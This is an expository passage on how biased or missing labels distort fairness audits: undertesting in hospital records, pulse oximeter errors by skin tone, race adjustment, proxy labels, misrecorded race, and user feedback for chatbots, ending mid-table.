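| Score | True value in both groups | Unrelated to flag, group 1 | Unrelated to flag, group 2 | Follows flag, group 1 | Follows flag, group 2 |
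|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 47% (80 of 170) | 42% (72 of 170) | 24% (40 of 170) | 45% (76 of 170) | 28% (48 of 170) |
| Sensitivity | 80% (80 of 100) | 80% (72 of 90) | 80% (40 of 50) | 84% (76 of 90) | 96% (48 of 50) |
| Specificity | 90% (810 of 900) | 89% (812 of 910) | 86% (820 of 950) | 90% (816 of 910) | 87% (828 of 950) |

When testing is unrelated to the model's flag, the model seems to raise far more false alarms in group 2. An auditor might respond by making the model flag fewer people in that group, even though doctors already miss half of the group's sick patients. The measured sensitivity is still correct, because the tested sick patients are a representative sample of all sick patients.

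When doctors are more likely to test patients the model flags, measured sensitivity in group 2 rises to 96%. The model missed 20 sick patients in that group, but doctors tested only 2 of them, so the other 18 count as correct negatives. The model appears to catch nearly every case in the group where doctors overlook the most disease. This can happen even if doctors never see the flag, because the symptoms that prompt a test may also trigger the flag, as in verification bias.

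### When faulty labels produce an unfair model

Chang and colleagues studied a related question: if researchers train a model on such labels, will it work equally well in each group when scored against the truth? They separate two conditions that are easy to confuse. Disparate censorship means that the groups have different overall testing rates, P(R = 1 | A = 0) ≠ P(R = 1 | A = 1). Undertesting means that doctors test one group less often than the other at the same level of risk. Formally, if P₀(t | r) and P₁(t | r) are the testing rates at risk r, group 1 is undertested relative to group 0 when

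∫ max(0, P₀(t | r) − P₁(t | r)) dr > 0

Unequal testing rates and undertesting can each occur without the other. Suppose half of group 1 and a tenth of group 2 are at high risk, and doctors test 80% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients in both groups. The overall testing rates are 45% and 17%, but there is no undertesting. If doctors instead tested only 30% of the high-risk and 4% of the low-risk patients in group 1, both groups would have an overall rate of 17% despite severe undertesting of group 1.

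Chang and colleagues measure performance by how well a model ranks patients, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. They compare the AUC within each group and the two cross-group versions, in which the sick patient comes from one group and the healthy patient from the other. They consider three settings.

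In the first setting, the groups have the same covariates, and the covariates predict disease in the same way. A model that isn't given a patient's group then performs equally well in both, even if doctors undertest one of them, because its inputs don't distinguish the groups. Chang and colleagues consider this setting unlikely in practice.

In the second setting, the groups' covariates differ, but patients with the same covariates have the same risk. Their theorem for this setting makes several assumptions:

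- A single risk score perfectly separates sick patients from healthy ones.
- The score follows a normal distribution in each group, with the same variance but possibly different means.
- Doctors test everyone whose score exceeds their group's threshold, and a small random share of the rest.

Under these assumptions, the gaps in ranking shrink to zero as the training data grow if either no sick patient goes untested, or the threshold for the higher-risk group is no higher than the other group's and lies in a suitable range. The proof uses the fact that a model can learn the right ranking from faulty labels if sicker patients are never more likely to be missed. Between the two thresholds, doctors test the higher-risk group and skip most of the other. As the score rises within this range, a larger share of patients belong to the higher-risk group, so doctors miss a smaller share of the sick.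 If doctors undertest the higher-risk group, the share they miss can rise with the score, and the model may learn to rank sicker patients below healthier ones.

In the third setting, the groups have the same covariates but the covariates predict disease differently, as when heart disease causes different symptoms in women and men. The theorem assumes that in each group a patient is sick exactly when a weighted sum of the covariates exceeds a cutoff. Doctors also use a weighted sum to decide whom to test, and they again test a small random share of everyone else. If the doctors' weights are proportional to the true ones in each group, the gaps shrink to zero for a model that knows the patient's group, even if doctors demand too much evidence before testing.

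Both theorems concern only how well a model ranks patients by risk. A model that estimates every patient's risk at half its true value ranks them perfectly, but a hospital that uses those estimates to treat only patients above a fixed risk would miss many whose true risk is above that threshold.

Chang and colleagues then simulated patients with ten covariates, training each model on 2,000 of them and repeating every simulation 100 times. In the second setting, they raised the testing threshold for the higher-risk group until 68% of its labels were wrong. The gap in AUC grew from 0.7 to 5.0 points and the cross-group gap from 3.9 to 16.6. When they instead raised the threshold for the lower-risk group until doctors missed nearly all its sick patients, the gap in AUC was only 1.0 points and the cross-group gap 5.7.

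They attribute this difference mainly to the lower-risk group having fewer sick patients to miss, and their detailed results support this. When about 15% of one group's labels were wrong, the gaps were about 0.8 and 4.5 points regardless of which group it was. The results also show that undertesting one group can harm the other. With the highest threshold for the higher-risk group, AUC fell from 99% to 90% in that group and from 98% to 85% in the fully tested group, so an auditor looking for the group with the lowest AUC would have picked the one whose labels were correct.

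In the third setting, the highest threshold for one group produced an AUC gap of 14 points even when doctors weighted the covariates correctly. According to the theorem, this gap would disappear with enough data, so 2,000 patients were evidently too few. When the threshold was set correctly but four of the ten covariates predicted disease in the opposite direction for that group, the gap was 13 points. Both faults together produced a gap of 27 points.

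Real doctors do not follow exact thresholds, and Chang and colleagues say it is unclear how far their own assumptions hold in practice. They suggest statistical tests to check whether covariates differ between groups and whether doctors apply different thresholds. They consider detecting undertesting in the third setting an open problem.

### Testing rates in hospital records

In the same 2022 paper, Chang and colleagues compared testing rates for 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a public Boston hospital database that researchers often use to train medical models. Seven of nine common tests were significantly less frequent in admissions of Black patients, and the other two showed no significant difference. They state that these lower rates do not prove undertesting. They did not adjust for how ill the patients were, so the rates show only disparate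 censorship.

Two years later, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) made a closer comparison in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, using emergency visits to the Boston hospital and another in Michigan. They paired each visit by a Black patient with a visit by a White patient of the same age and sex, with the same main complaint and urgency score from the intake nurse, and left out visits without a match. In Boston, the gap in blood count testing fell from 9.1 percentage points before matching to 1.7 after it. Much of the original gap therefore reflected differences in who came to the emergency department and why; White patients, for instance, were nine years older on average.

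| Test | All Boston admissions (2022): White, Black | Matched Boston emergency visits (2024): White, Black |
|---|---|---|
| Blood count | 73.7%, 68.2% | 63.0%, 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 71.3%, 63.7% | 63.2%, 61.7% |
| Blood culture | 15.2%, 13.0% | 10.3%, 9.5% |
| Troponin | 8.7%, 8.6% | 17.2%, 19.3% |

After matching, Black patients were still less likely to have a blood culture, which detects infection in the blood, but more likely to have a troponin test, which detects damage to the heart. The results in Michigan were similar. If these differences also held among sick patients, a researcher who counted untested patients as healthy would record about 8% fewer bloodstream infections in Black patients than in equally sick White patients, but about 12% more cases of heart damage. Records from the same hospital could therefore bias a model of infection and a model of heart damage in opposite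 directions.

Nobody can tell from these data whether the differences hold among sick patients. In Boston, the matched comparison included only 51% of Black patients' visits and 19% of White patients' visits. Patients with the same complaint and urgency score can also differ in ways that only the doctor saw. The urgency score might be biased, though matching without it gave similar results.

A comparison of sepsis patients found even less evidence of undertesting by race. Pradhan and colleagues studied lactate measurements in 15,601 intensive care patients at the Boston hospital. Lactate is a substance in the blood that doctors use to diagnose septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. After adjustment for severity and other factors, Black patients had slightly higher odds than White patients of having their lactate measured on the first day (odds ratio 1.19, 95% interval 1.06 to 1.34).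 Women were as likely as men to have a first measurement but had about 6% fewer measurements per day over their stay.

Fewer repeat measurements can produce false negatives even when every patient is tested at least once. If the recorded outcome is whether lactate ever rose above some level, a rise is more likely to be missed in a patient who is measured less often. If women have fewer repeat measurements than men, their labels could be slightly less sensitive even when the same share of each group is tested.

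The study itself has a selective-labels problem. It includes only patients whose records met the definition of sepsis, which relies partly on tests, so it would miss patients whose infections no doctor looked for. Non-White patients also had higher median lactate on the first day than White patients (2.5 compared with 2.2). Some of the extra testing of Black patients may therefore reflect more severe illness than the adjustment captured.

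### How a deployed model changes its own labels

Once a hospital starts using a model, the model can influence who gets tested. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) examines models meant to reduce unnecessary blood tests. When a doctor orders a test whose result the model can predict with confidence, an alert suggests cancelling it. If doctors comply, there are no labels for the cases the model predicts most confidently. The remaining cases are harder to predict, so the model appears to have got worse.

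Corbin and colleagues trained three such models on Stanford hospital records to predict abnormal results for troponin, sodium and hematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells). They then simulated the alerts on 10,000 later tests for each model. The AUC calculated from the remaining tests was up to 20% below the true AUC. They warn that a hospital might abandon a successful model because of such a drop.

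The apparent decline can also differ between groups. Suppose a model catches 80 of 100 abnormal results in each of two groups. In group 1, it is confident and correct about 60 of them and catches 20 of the other 40. In group 2, it is confident and correct about 20 and catches 60 of the other 80. Once doctors cancel the tests with predictable results, measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 50% in group 1 and to 75% in group 2, so the model looks worse for the group in which it was more often confident and correct.

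Corbin and colleagues propose withholding a small random share of the alerts. If the hospital withholds 5%, each result from those cases represents 20 similar cases. In their simulations, weighting the results this way recovered the true AUC, although the estimates became less precise as the share of withheld alerts shrank. They discard the results of tests that doctors order despite an alert, because those doctors may know something about the patient missing from the record.

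A model that recommends tests has the opposite effect on its labels, because the patients it flags get tested and their outcomes are recorded. In the earlier example, measured sensitivity in group 2 was 80% when testing was unrelated to the flag and 96% when testing followed it. If a hospital began testing according to the flag, measured sensitivity could rise in this way even if the model detected no more of the sick patients. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens describe how this can become a feedback loop: a model trained on labels from an undertested group underestimates that group's risk, doctors who trust it order fewer tests for the group, and the next model learns from even fewer recorded cases.

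### Fairness among the accepted

Some fairness measures do not reflect any differences in selection if the auditor calculates them only from people with labels. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove this for lenders, who must accept applicants to learn whether they can repay. For each of three measures of disparity between groups, they show that a value of zero among accepted applicants does not imply zero among all applicants.

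The result is most extreme for equality of opportunity, which requires a lender to accept the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group. If each group has 100 creditworthy applicants and the lender accepts 90 in one and 50 in the other, the true disparity is 40 percentage points. But if the data include only accepted applicants, the acceptance rate among creditworthy people is 100% in both groups, so the measured disparity is always zero. Similarly, if a hospital's data include only tested patients, every sick patient in the data has been tested, even if doctors sent many other sick people home untested.

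Valdrighi and colleagues simulated lenders that learn from experience. Three algorithms tried to limit disparity but measured it only among accepted applicants, and they ended with true disparities of 30 to 41 points. An algorithm that pursued only profit ended with 38 points. Their own algorithm predicts the missing labels and deliberately accepts some applicants it is uncertain about to improve those predictions. It reduced the disparity to 3 points but earned less, turning 1,000 units of money into 1,246, compared with about 1,625 for the others.

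Predicted labels bring their own error, which Valdrighi and colleagues calculate for the disparity in creditworthiness itself:

measured disparity = true disparity + (r₁ε₁ − r₂ε₂)

Here r is the share of a group without labels, and ε is the average error (predicted minus true) of the predictions for those people. Counting untested patients as healthy means predicting zero for all of them, so rε is minus the share of the group that is both sick and untested. In the example with two groups of 1,000, doctors tested 90 of the 100 sick patients in one group and 50 of the 100 in the other, so rε is −1 percentage point for the first and −5 for the second. The groups therefore appear 4 points apart, although both have a disease rate of 10%.

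## Clinical outcomes recorded with different errors in different groups

Counting untested patients as healthy adds false negatives to a record, but test results can also be wrong. If test errors are more common in one group than in another, a comparison between the groups can be biased even when every patient has a label. The best-studied case is the pulse oximeter, a fingertip clip that estimates blood oxygen. It misses low oxygen more often in people with dark skin.

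### The recorded rate

Let p be a group's true rate of harm, and let Se and Sp be the label's sensitivity and specificity in that group. The label catches a share Se of the harmful cases and wrongly marks a share 1 − Sp of the harmless ones, so

recorded rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, apply this formula to a diagnosis with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. If 10% of patients have the disease, the records show 16%. If 25% have it, the records also show 25%. They are wrong for 15% of patients, but 7.5% are missed cases and 7.5% are false diagnoses, so the errors cancel out in the overall rate.

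If the label has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups, subtracting one recorded rate from the other gives

recorded gap = (Se + Sp − 1) × true gap

In this example the multiplier is 0.6, so a true gap of 20 percentage points appears as 12. Equal errors cannot create or reverse a gap if the label is better than chance, but they make gaps harder to detect. With true rates of 10% and 30%, an auditor would need about three times as many of these labels as perfect ones to detect the difference. The ratio between the groups' rates also shrinks, from 3 to 1.75. Goldstein and colleagues point out that the ratio stays almost the same if specificity is nearly perfect, however low the sensitivity, because both rates are then multiplied by the same number.

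Unequal errors can do more damage, as the second and third examples show.

| Example | Group | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors | 1 | 10% | 70% | 90% | 16% |
| | 2 | 30% | 70% | 90% | 28% |
| Gap created | 1 | 10% | 80% | 95% | 12.5% |
| | 2 | 10% | 80% | 90% | 17% |
| Gap reversed | 1 | 10% | 90% | 95% | 13.5% |
| | 2 | 15% | 50% | 95% | 11.8% |

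In the second example, a 5-point difference in specificity creates a gap of 4.5 points. A 5-point difference in sensitivity would have created a gap of 0.5 points, because sensitivity affects the 10% of cases that are harmful and specificity affects the other 90%. When harm is rare, an auditor should worry most about false alarms that are more common in one group.

The recorded rate is a single number that depends on three unknowns, so an auditor cannot work out the label errors from it alone. The auditor needs to compare some of the labels with a better measurement, and can then invert the formula to correct the rate. Such validation studies are expensive and usually small, which makes it hard to show that error rates are the same in every group. Goldstein and colleagues therefore argue that analysts should assume by default that error rates differ between groups.

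Turning a continuous measurement into a yes-or-no label can make error rates differ between groups. A thermometer that is sometimes off by half a degree will misclassify more people in a group where many temperatures are close to the cutoff for fever, even if it is equally accurate for everyone. Pulse oximeters have this problem and are also more accurate for some groups than others.

### How a small average error hides many missed cases

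A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Measuring it accurately requires blood from an artery. Melanin, the main pigment in skin, absorbs both kinds of light. Researchers traditionally expected this not to matter because the device uses only the part of the signal that pulses with the heartbeat, and the light absorbed by the skin is constant (Martin, Johns and colleagues, 2024, *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*).

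*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five cheap models that England's National Health Service had lent to people with covid-19 at home. The researchers studied 903 patients on ventilators in 24 intensive care units and deliberately recruited more people with darker skin. Each unit received two models chosen at random. Staff put both on the patient's hand just before taking a routine blood sample through a catheter already in an artery, which produced 11,018 pairs of readings. The researchers measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which records the light reflected by the skin, rather than using ethnicity or a colour chart.

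At the same true saturation, the devices read on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a patient with typical dark skin than for one with typical light skin. The health service had told patients at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the five devices read above 94% between 1.2% and 26.9% of the time for light skin, and 7.6% to 62.2% of the time for dark skin. Depending on the device, such misses were 2.3 to 7.1 times as common for dark skin as for light skin.

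A simple model shows how such a small shift can have this effect. Suppose patients have a true saturation of 91% and a device's readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the device reads 0.75 points too low for light skin and 0.75 points too high for dark skin. To exceed 94%, a reading must be 3.75 points above the average for light skin, but only 2.25 points above it for dark skin. This happens 3% of the time for light skin and 13% for dark skin. If the device read 2 points higher for everyone, the miss rates would be 19% and 45%. The ratio would be smaller, but the device would miss many more patients with dark skin. The worst device in the study had a similar pattern, missing 26.9% of cases in light skin and 62.2% in dark skin.

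The international standard for pulse oximeters would not detect the difference in this example. It judges them by root mean square error, which combines the average error with the random spread:

root mean square error = √(average error² + standard deviation²)

Squaring removes the sign of the average error, so the original device scores 2.14 points for both skin tones. In their data, Martin, Doidge and colleagues found no consistent relationship between this score and skin tone. The standard also requires readings from only 10 people and has no requirements about their skin tone. In draft guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration asks for at least 150 people with diverse skin tones. But it would accept a difference in average error of up to 1.5 points, about the largest the study found, across a range of skin tones slightly wider than the one compared here.

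The devices gave fewer false alarms for dark skin, so Martin, Doidge and colleagues reject the simple view that the devices work worse for dark skin. But lower sensitivity and higher specificity both reduce the recorded rate of low oxygen, so fewer false alarms do not make the recorded rates fairer. Suppose an AI system adjusts patients' oxygen supply, and 16% of patients in each group truly have low oxygen. An auditor checks with the worst device, which gives false alarms for 10% of light-skinned patients without low oxygen and 5% of dark-skinned patients without it. The recorded rates would then be 20% and 10%, and the AI system would look twice as safe for patients with dark skin.

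Subtracting each group's average error would not fully solve the problem. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) shows that the whole distribution of readings differs by race. If errors averaged zero in both groups but had a standard deviation of 2 points in one and 3 in the other, a true saturation of 91% would still produce a reading above 94% in 7% of cases in the first group and 16% in the second. In *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) model the average error and the spread together. They suggest hardware with light sources that each emit a single wavelength.

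### What earlier hospital records could show

These results can be consistent with those of EquiOx, a study of 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco, even though its oximeters generally read too low. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025), readings were too low in every skin-tone category, by a median of 1.7 points overall. After adjustment, the underestimate was 0.5 points smaller for dark skin than for light skin. But the English study also found that oximeters read too low at high saturations and too high at low ones, and most of its patients had high saturations. Oximeters can therefore read too low on average for a group and still miss many of its dangerous cases. In EquiOx, one reading in five was too high, and this was more likely for patients with dark skin and for patients whose oxygen was truly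 low.

EquiOx had little data for estimating the size of that danger. MIMS's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance* reports that only 14% of the study's patients had dark skin, and that its lead investigator, Carolyn Hendrickson, called for larger studies with more such patients and more readings at low saturation.

Most of the data on this question come from older hospital records. A 2020 Michigan study found occult hypoxaemia, dangerously low oxygen despite a reassuring reading, in 11.4% of Black patients and 3.4% of White patients. Parr, Beech and colleagues (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, combined 15 studies with 207,464 patients and found the condition 1.67 times as common in Black patients as in White patients. They rated every study at moderate risk of bias, partly because the researchers had no control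 over how hospitals collected the readings.

These studies could include only patients who had an arterial blood test. *Racial Bias with Pulse Oximetry* (2020), on the emergency medicine site REBEL EM, points out that the test is painful and carries some risk, so doctors don't order it for everyone. They are more likely to order it when a patient looks worse than the oximeter reading suggests, so the records probably overstate how common occult hypoxaemia is. If, in both groups, patients with occult hypoxaemia were three times as likely as others to have the test, the odds formula would put the true rates behind the Michigan figures at about 4.1% and 1.2%. Both would be roughly a third of the published rates, but the odds ratio between the groups would be unchanged.

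Selective testing could explain the whole racial gap only if the response ratio were about 3.7 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, though a smaller difference could explain part of it. The records would exaggerate the gap if doctors waited for stronger signs of illness before testing Black patients, and understate it if doctors more often overlooked such signs in Black patients who had occult hypoxaemia. It is impossible to tell from the records alone which happened.

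Two other features of the records could bias the comparison:

- **Timing.** In the record-based studies that Martin, Johns and colleagues reviewed, up to 30 minutes separated the oximeter reading from the blood test. A patient's oxygen can change in that time, which adds random error. If this raised the standard deviation in the earlier model from 2 points to 3, the miss rates would rise from 3% and 13% to 11% and 23%. Occult hypoxaemia would look more common in both groups, while the ratio between them would fall from about 4 to 2.
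- **Severity.** Some studies reported the share of reassuring readings that were wrong. Like positive predictive value, this share depends on how common the condition is, so it can differ between groups even if the device is equally accurate for both.

Newer studies fix some of these problems. Hendrickson told Healio (2025) that EquiOx staff watched the oximeter at the bedside and timed readings to match the blood test, which removes the timing error. But EquiOx excluded patients who had no arterial blood sample. In the English study, patients already had a catheter and had blood taken routinely, so sampling probably depended less on a doctor's momentary suspicion. But all of them were on ventilators, whereas the devices are meant for people at home.

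Laboratory studies avoid selective testing by taking blood from every volunteer. The APSF, an American foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia, notes that these studies also found a bias, but a smaller one than appeared in the Michigan data. In one of them, oximeters read at most 0.93 points too high on average for dark skin at saturations above 80%. A bias of this size is still a concern, because the English study found large differences in missed cases from similar average shifts.

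Some prospective studies found no effect of skin tone, including 9 of the 18 that Martin, Johns and colleagues reviewed. Few of these could have detected an effect. The largest had 400 patients, but only one was in its darkest skin-tone category. Another had 100 patients with dark skin, but most of their true saturations were above 95%, where missed hypoxaemia cannot occur.

### Family history and race adjustment

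Errors can also affect a model's inputs. Doctors ask about relatives with cancer because a family history can raise a patient's own risk, but they record the answers unevenly. Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients in two American health systems. In the Utah system, 42.8% of White patients and 17.3% of Black patients had any family history of cancer on record. The figures were 40.0% for English speakers and 18.4% for Spanish speakers. Unless the groups with fewer recorded histories really had less cancer in their families, a tool that uses these records to offer genetic counselling would overlook more eligible patients in those groups.

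Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested whether adding the patient's race to a model could compensate for errors that differ between groups. They used a study that asked 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States about their family history of colorectal cancer and followed them for ten years. Black participants reported a family history less often than White participants (5.9% compared with 8.4%) and more often said they didn't know, although they developed the disease slightly more often. A reported family history raised the odds of the disease by 74% for White participants but made no detectable difference for Black participants.

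A model that ignored race raised predicted risk by the same intermediate amount for everyone with a family history. It underestimated the risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. The race-adjusted model let both the baseline risk and the effect of family history differ by race, and its predictions matched the actual risks better in both groups. With this model, the Black share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, so more Black participants might be offered screening.

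Zink and colleagues attribute the weak effect of family history among Black participants largely to under-reporting, but simple arithmetic suggests that under-reporting cannot fully explain it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a family history, which doubles their risk from 1% to 2%. If only 40 report it, the average risk among everyone who reports no history rises from 1% to 1.06%, so a reported history still almost doubles the risk. False reports weaken the association much more. If 45 of the 900 people without a family history also reported one, perhaps because they confused one cancer with another, people who reported a history would have only about 1.4 times the risk of those who didn't. Chance could also explain some of the weak effect, because the data are compatible with family history increasing the odds by up to 29% among Black participants.

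Much of the shift in who counted as high-risk probably came from the baseline adjustment, since 94% of Black participants reported no family history. Black participants without a reported family history had 38% higher odds of the disease than similar White participants. Zink and colleagues say this difference probably has several causes, including unequal access to screening and care. The adjusted model was hardly better at ranking Black participants by risk, with an AUC of 0.611 for them, up from 0.608. Knowing a patient's race can correct the average prediction for a group, but it does not show which patients have an unrecorded family history.

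Zink and colleagues acknowledge that some existing race adjustments rest on poor data or racist beliefs, and that doctors have mistaken the effects of social conditions for biological differences. An adjustment can also lower the predicted risk for Black patients and reduce their access to care, although here it did the opposite. It also reduces the weight given to family history equally for all Black patients, including those who know theirs well. Zink and colleagues regard better data as the longer-term solution.

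### Proxy labels

Race adjustment can make predictions less fair if the outcome label is biased. Proxy labels, which stand in for outcomes that are hard to measure, are often biased. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) discusses a well-known example in which an algorithm selected patients for extra medical support by predicting their healthcare costs, on the assumption that people who need more care cost more. Its cost predictions were accurate for both Black and White patients. But among patients with the same score, Black patients had more active chronic conditions, because unequal access to care meant less was spent on them for the same need.

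Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year in group 1 and $1,500 in group 2. A model that knows each patient's group and conditions can predict costs perfectly. But a predicted cost of $6,000 corresponds to three conditions in group 1 and four in group 2, so if a programme admits patients whose predicted cost is above $6,000, patients in group 2 have to be sicker to get in.

Without group membership as an input, the model will predict $1,750 for each condition if the groups are the same size and equally sick, and patients with the same score will have the same number of conditions. This model is fairer if the programme is meant to serve need. But an auditor who compared its predictions with actual costs would find them too low for group 1 and too high for group 2, and might "correct" the model by adding group membership back in.

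Mhasawade and colleagues therefore ask when calibration against a proxy says anything about calibration against the true outcome. For a proxy that results from the outcome, as cost results from need, their basic condition is that people with the same true outcome have the same distribution of proxy values in every group. With yes-or-no labels, this means equal sensitivity and specificity. If the errors also do not depend on the model's score s, the recorded-rate formula applies at each score:

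P(Y* = 1 | s, a) = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × P(Y = 1 | s, a)

A difference in calibration between groups then appears smaller than it is, but does not vanish or change direction. For more complicated outcomes, even an unbiased proxy can hide a difference. For example, two groups might have the same average number of cases, counting severe and mild together, even though one has more severe cases. Mhasawade and colleagues show that a calibration gap on an unbiased proxy implies a gap on the true outcome, but that without further assumptions, the absence of a gap on the proxy does not rule one out on the true outcome.

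Some proxies come before the outcome instead, as high blood pressure comes before a stroke. If people with the same blood pressure have the same risk of stroke in every group, equal calibration for blood pressure guarantees equal calibration for stroke. A calibration gap for blood pressure does not necessarily mean a gap for stroke. These implications are the reverse of those for proxies that come after the outcome.

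A second proxy can reveal a problem with the first, as the count of chronic conditions did for cost, but the second proxy also needs justification. The count includes only diagnosed conditions, so if Black patients had less access to diagnosis as well as treatment, it understated the true difference in need.

### Missing or wrong group membership

We have so far assumed that the group variable A is correct for everyone. In the older oximeter studies, A was ethnicity, a poor substitute for skin tone. All 18 record-based studies in the review by Martin, Johns and colleagues relied on ethnicity, and none measured skin tone. People who call themselves Black have a wide range of skin tones, so averaging over them can hide how often oximeters fail for people with the darkest skin.

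Even when race or ethnicity is the characteristic of interest, the recorded value may be missing or may differ between sources. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, linked the records of 5.86 million American primary care patients to their answers in the census and related surveys. The medical records lacked race and ethnicity for 19.3% of patients, ranging from 17.7% of those whom the Census Bureau recorded as White to 39.1% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. Among the 4.72 million patients with a value in both sources, the values differed for 8.0%.

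Mistakes in recording patients' groups have the greatest effect on small groups. Suppose a health system has 100,000 patients in a large group, 10% of whom have diabetes, and 1,000 in a small group, 20% of whom have it. If the system records 1% of the large group as members of the small one, the small group doubles in size and its recorded rate falls to 15%. The large group's rate hardly changes. Ouyang and colleagues' counts suggest this example is realistic. Clinics recorded about 12,700 of the linked patients as Pacific Islanders, but the Census Bureau recorded roughly four fifths of them as something else.

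Switching from the clinics' race categories to the Census Bureau's raised the recorded rate of type 2 diabetes among Pacific Islanders from 13.7% to 17.0% and lowered it among White patients from 12.4% to 11.5%. The gap between the groups grew from 1.4 percentage points, which could have been due to chance, to 5.5. Missing values contributed to the change because the clinics' comparison left out patients with no race in their medical record. In that group, 7.1% of White patients and 13.0% of Pacific Islanders had diabetes.

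Some of the disagreement comes from the forms. Most patients whom the Census Bureau recorded as multiracial but whose clinic listed only one race attended large practices with no multiracial patients on record, which suggests that those practices did not offer the option. The census isn't a perfect standard either. Among 270,230 people who answered both the 2020 census and a similar government survey between 2019 and 2022, the two answers differed for 5.1%. One person often answers for a whole household, and people can change how they identify. Ouyang and colleagues therefore avoid calling either source correct. An auditor can at least compute the gap with each source and check whether the conclusion changes.

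Group membership can also be recorded too late for an audit. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) followed 5.3 million adults whose race was eventually recorded in a similar set of primary care records. For 73% of them it was recorded after a delay, and for more than half the delay was at least 60 days. The patients with delays were older and less healthy on average, so an early audit would tend to underestimate how common diseases and tests were.

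Gosciak and colleagues reconstructed what an auditor would have found immediately after the first quarter of 2018, when race was available for only 59% of the patients studied for that quarter. Across the six health outcomes they examined, the early rates were wrong by an average of 2.15 percentage points. Comparisons between groups were often more accurate than the rates, because the groups' errors tended to go in the same direction. For a common diabetes test, the average error was 4.8 points in a group's rate but 1.3 points in the gap between two groups.

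That cancellation was less reliable in smaller populations. In Arkansas, an early audit would have shown almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a gap of more than 5 points. For individual practices, 13% of the early estimates were wrong by more than 10 points.

Auditors often predict missing race data from names and addresses. Gosciak and colleagues found that a standard method did this well for Hispanic patients, with an AUC of 94%, but poorly for American Indians and Alaska Natives, with an AUC of 68%. The method did not substantially reduce the errors in comparisons between groups across all the outcomes. Waiting for race to be recorded worked better. After three years, race was available for 99.85% of the patients, and the average error in the rates had fallen below 0.1 points. This was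 a best case, because the study had excluded about 900,000 patients whose race never appeared in a usable form.

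## User feedback and self-reports as evidence about AI systems

Companies often learn how well a chatbot works from its users, who can vote an answer up or down, file a complaint or fill in a questionnaire. The resulting labels have much the same weaknesses as clinical records. Most users never respond, and some who do misjudge what happened to them.

| Clinical records | User feedback |
|---|---|
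| A doctor orders a test because the patient looks ill | A user votes because the answer was unusually good or bad |
| Researchers count untested patients as healthy | A company counts conversations without a complaint as harmless |
| A test misses the disease | A user doesn't realise that the advice was harmful |
| A test misses it more often in one group | One group notices harm less often, or rates more generously |
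| A patient goes to another hospital | A user gives up on the chatbot, or leaves a trial early |

Missing user feedback is harder to correct for than missing medical test results in one respect. A doctor orders a test before knowing the result, so the records could in principle include every reason for the order, which would make the labels missing at random (MAR). A user already has an opinion of the answer when deciding whether to vote, and often votes because of that opinion. Feedback is therefore likely to be missing not at random (MNAR), however much the company records about its users and their questions.

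Votes are also rare. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat assistant for software developers, users voted on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), fewer than 2% of AI-written reports received a vote. Both studies therefore used substitutes for votes.

The developer study inferred satisfaction from the user's next message, which was available in about 67% of conversations. This introduces another selection problem, because users have to write again to get a bad answer fixed but can leave without replying after a good one. The study of research tools used clicks and return visits. Users came back after 62.3% of the reports that an AI judge rated as high quality and 54.7% of those it rated as low quality. By the formula for recorded gaps, if one group received low-quality reports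 20 percentage points more often than another, their return rates would differ by only 1.5 points.

### Correcting votes with assumptions about response rates

In the simulation mentioned earlier, Morandi and Viswanathan, of the technology company Cisco, also tested a model that makes firmer assumptions about response rates. They used 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection in which each prompt has four AI answers scored by GPT-4 from 1 to 10. They counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory, which made the true quality 62.5%. Software then sorted the prompts by meaning into 18 topics. The researchers dropped the 49% of prompts it couldn't place, which left 10,232 answers.

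They then simulated the votes. In each topic, between 2% and 12% of satisfied users voted, and dissatisfied users were between 1 and 10 times as likely to vote. Every vote agreed with GPT-4's score. About 17% of answers received a vote.

| Method | Estimated quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes that were positive | 26.2% | |
| Votes weighted by how common each topic is | 37.9% | |
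| Model with the same response rates in every topic | 84.7% | 83.2–86.0% |
| Model with separate response rates and vague priors | 30.0% | 14.0–52.7% |
| Model with separate response rates and informed priors | 54.8% | 37.6–72.0% |

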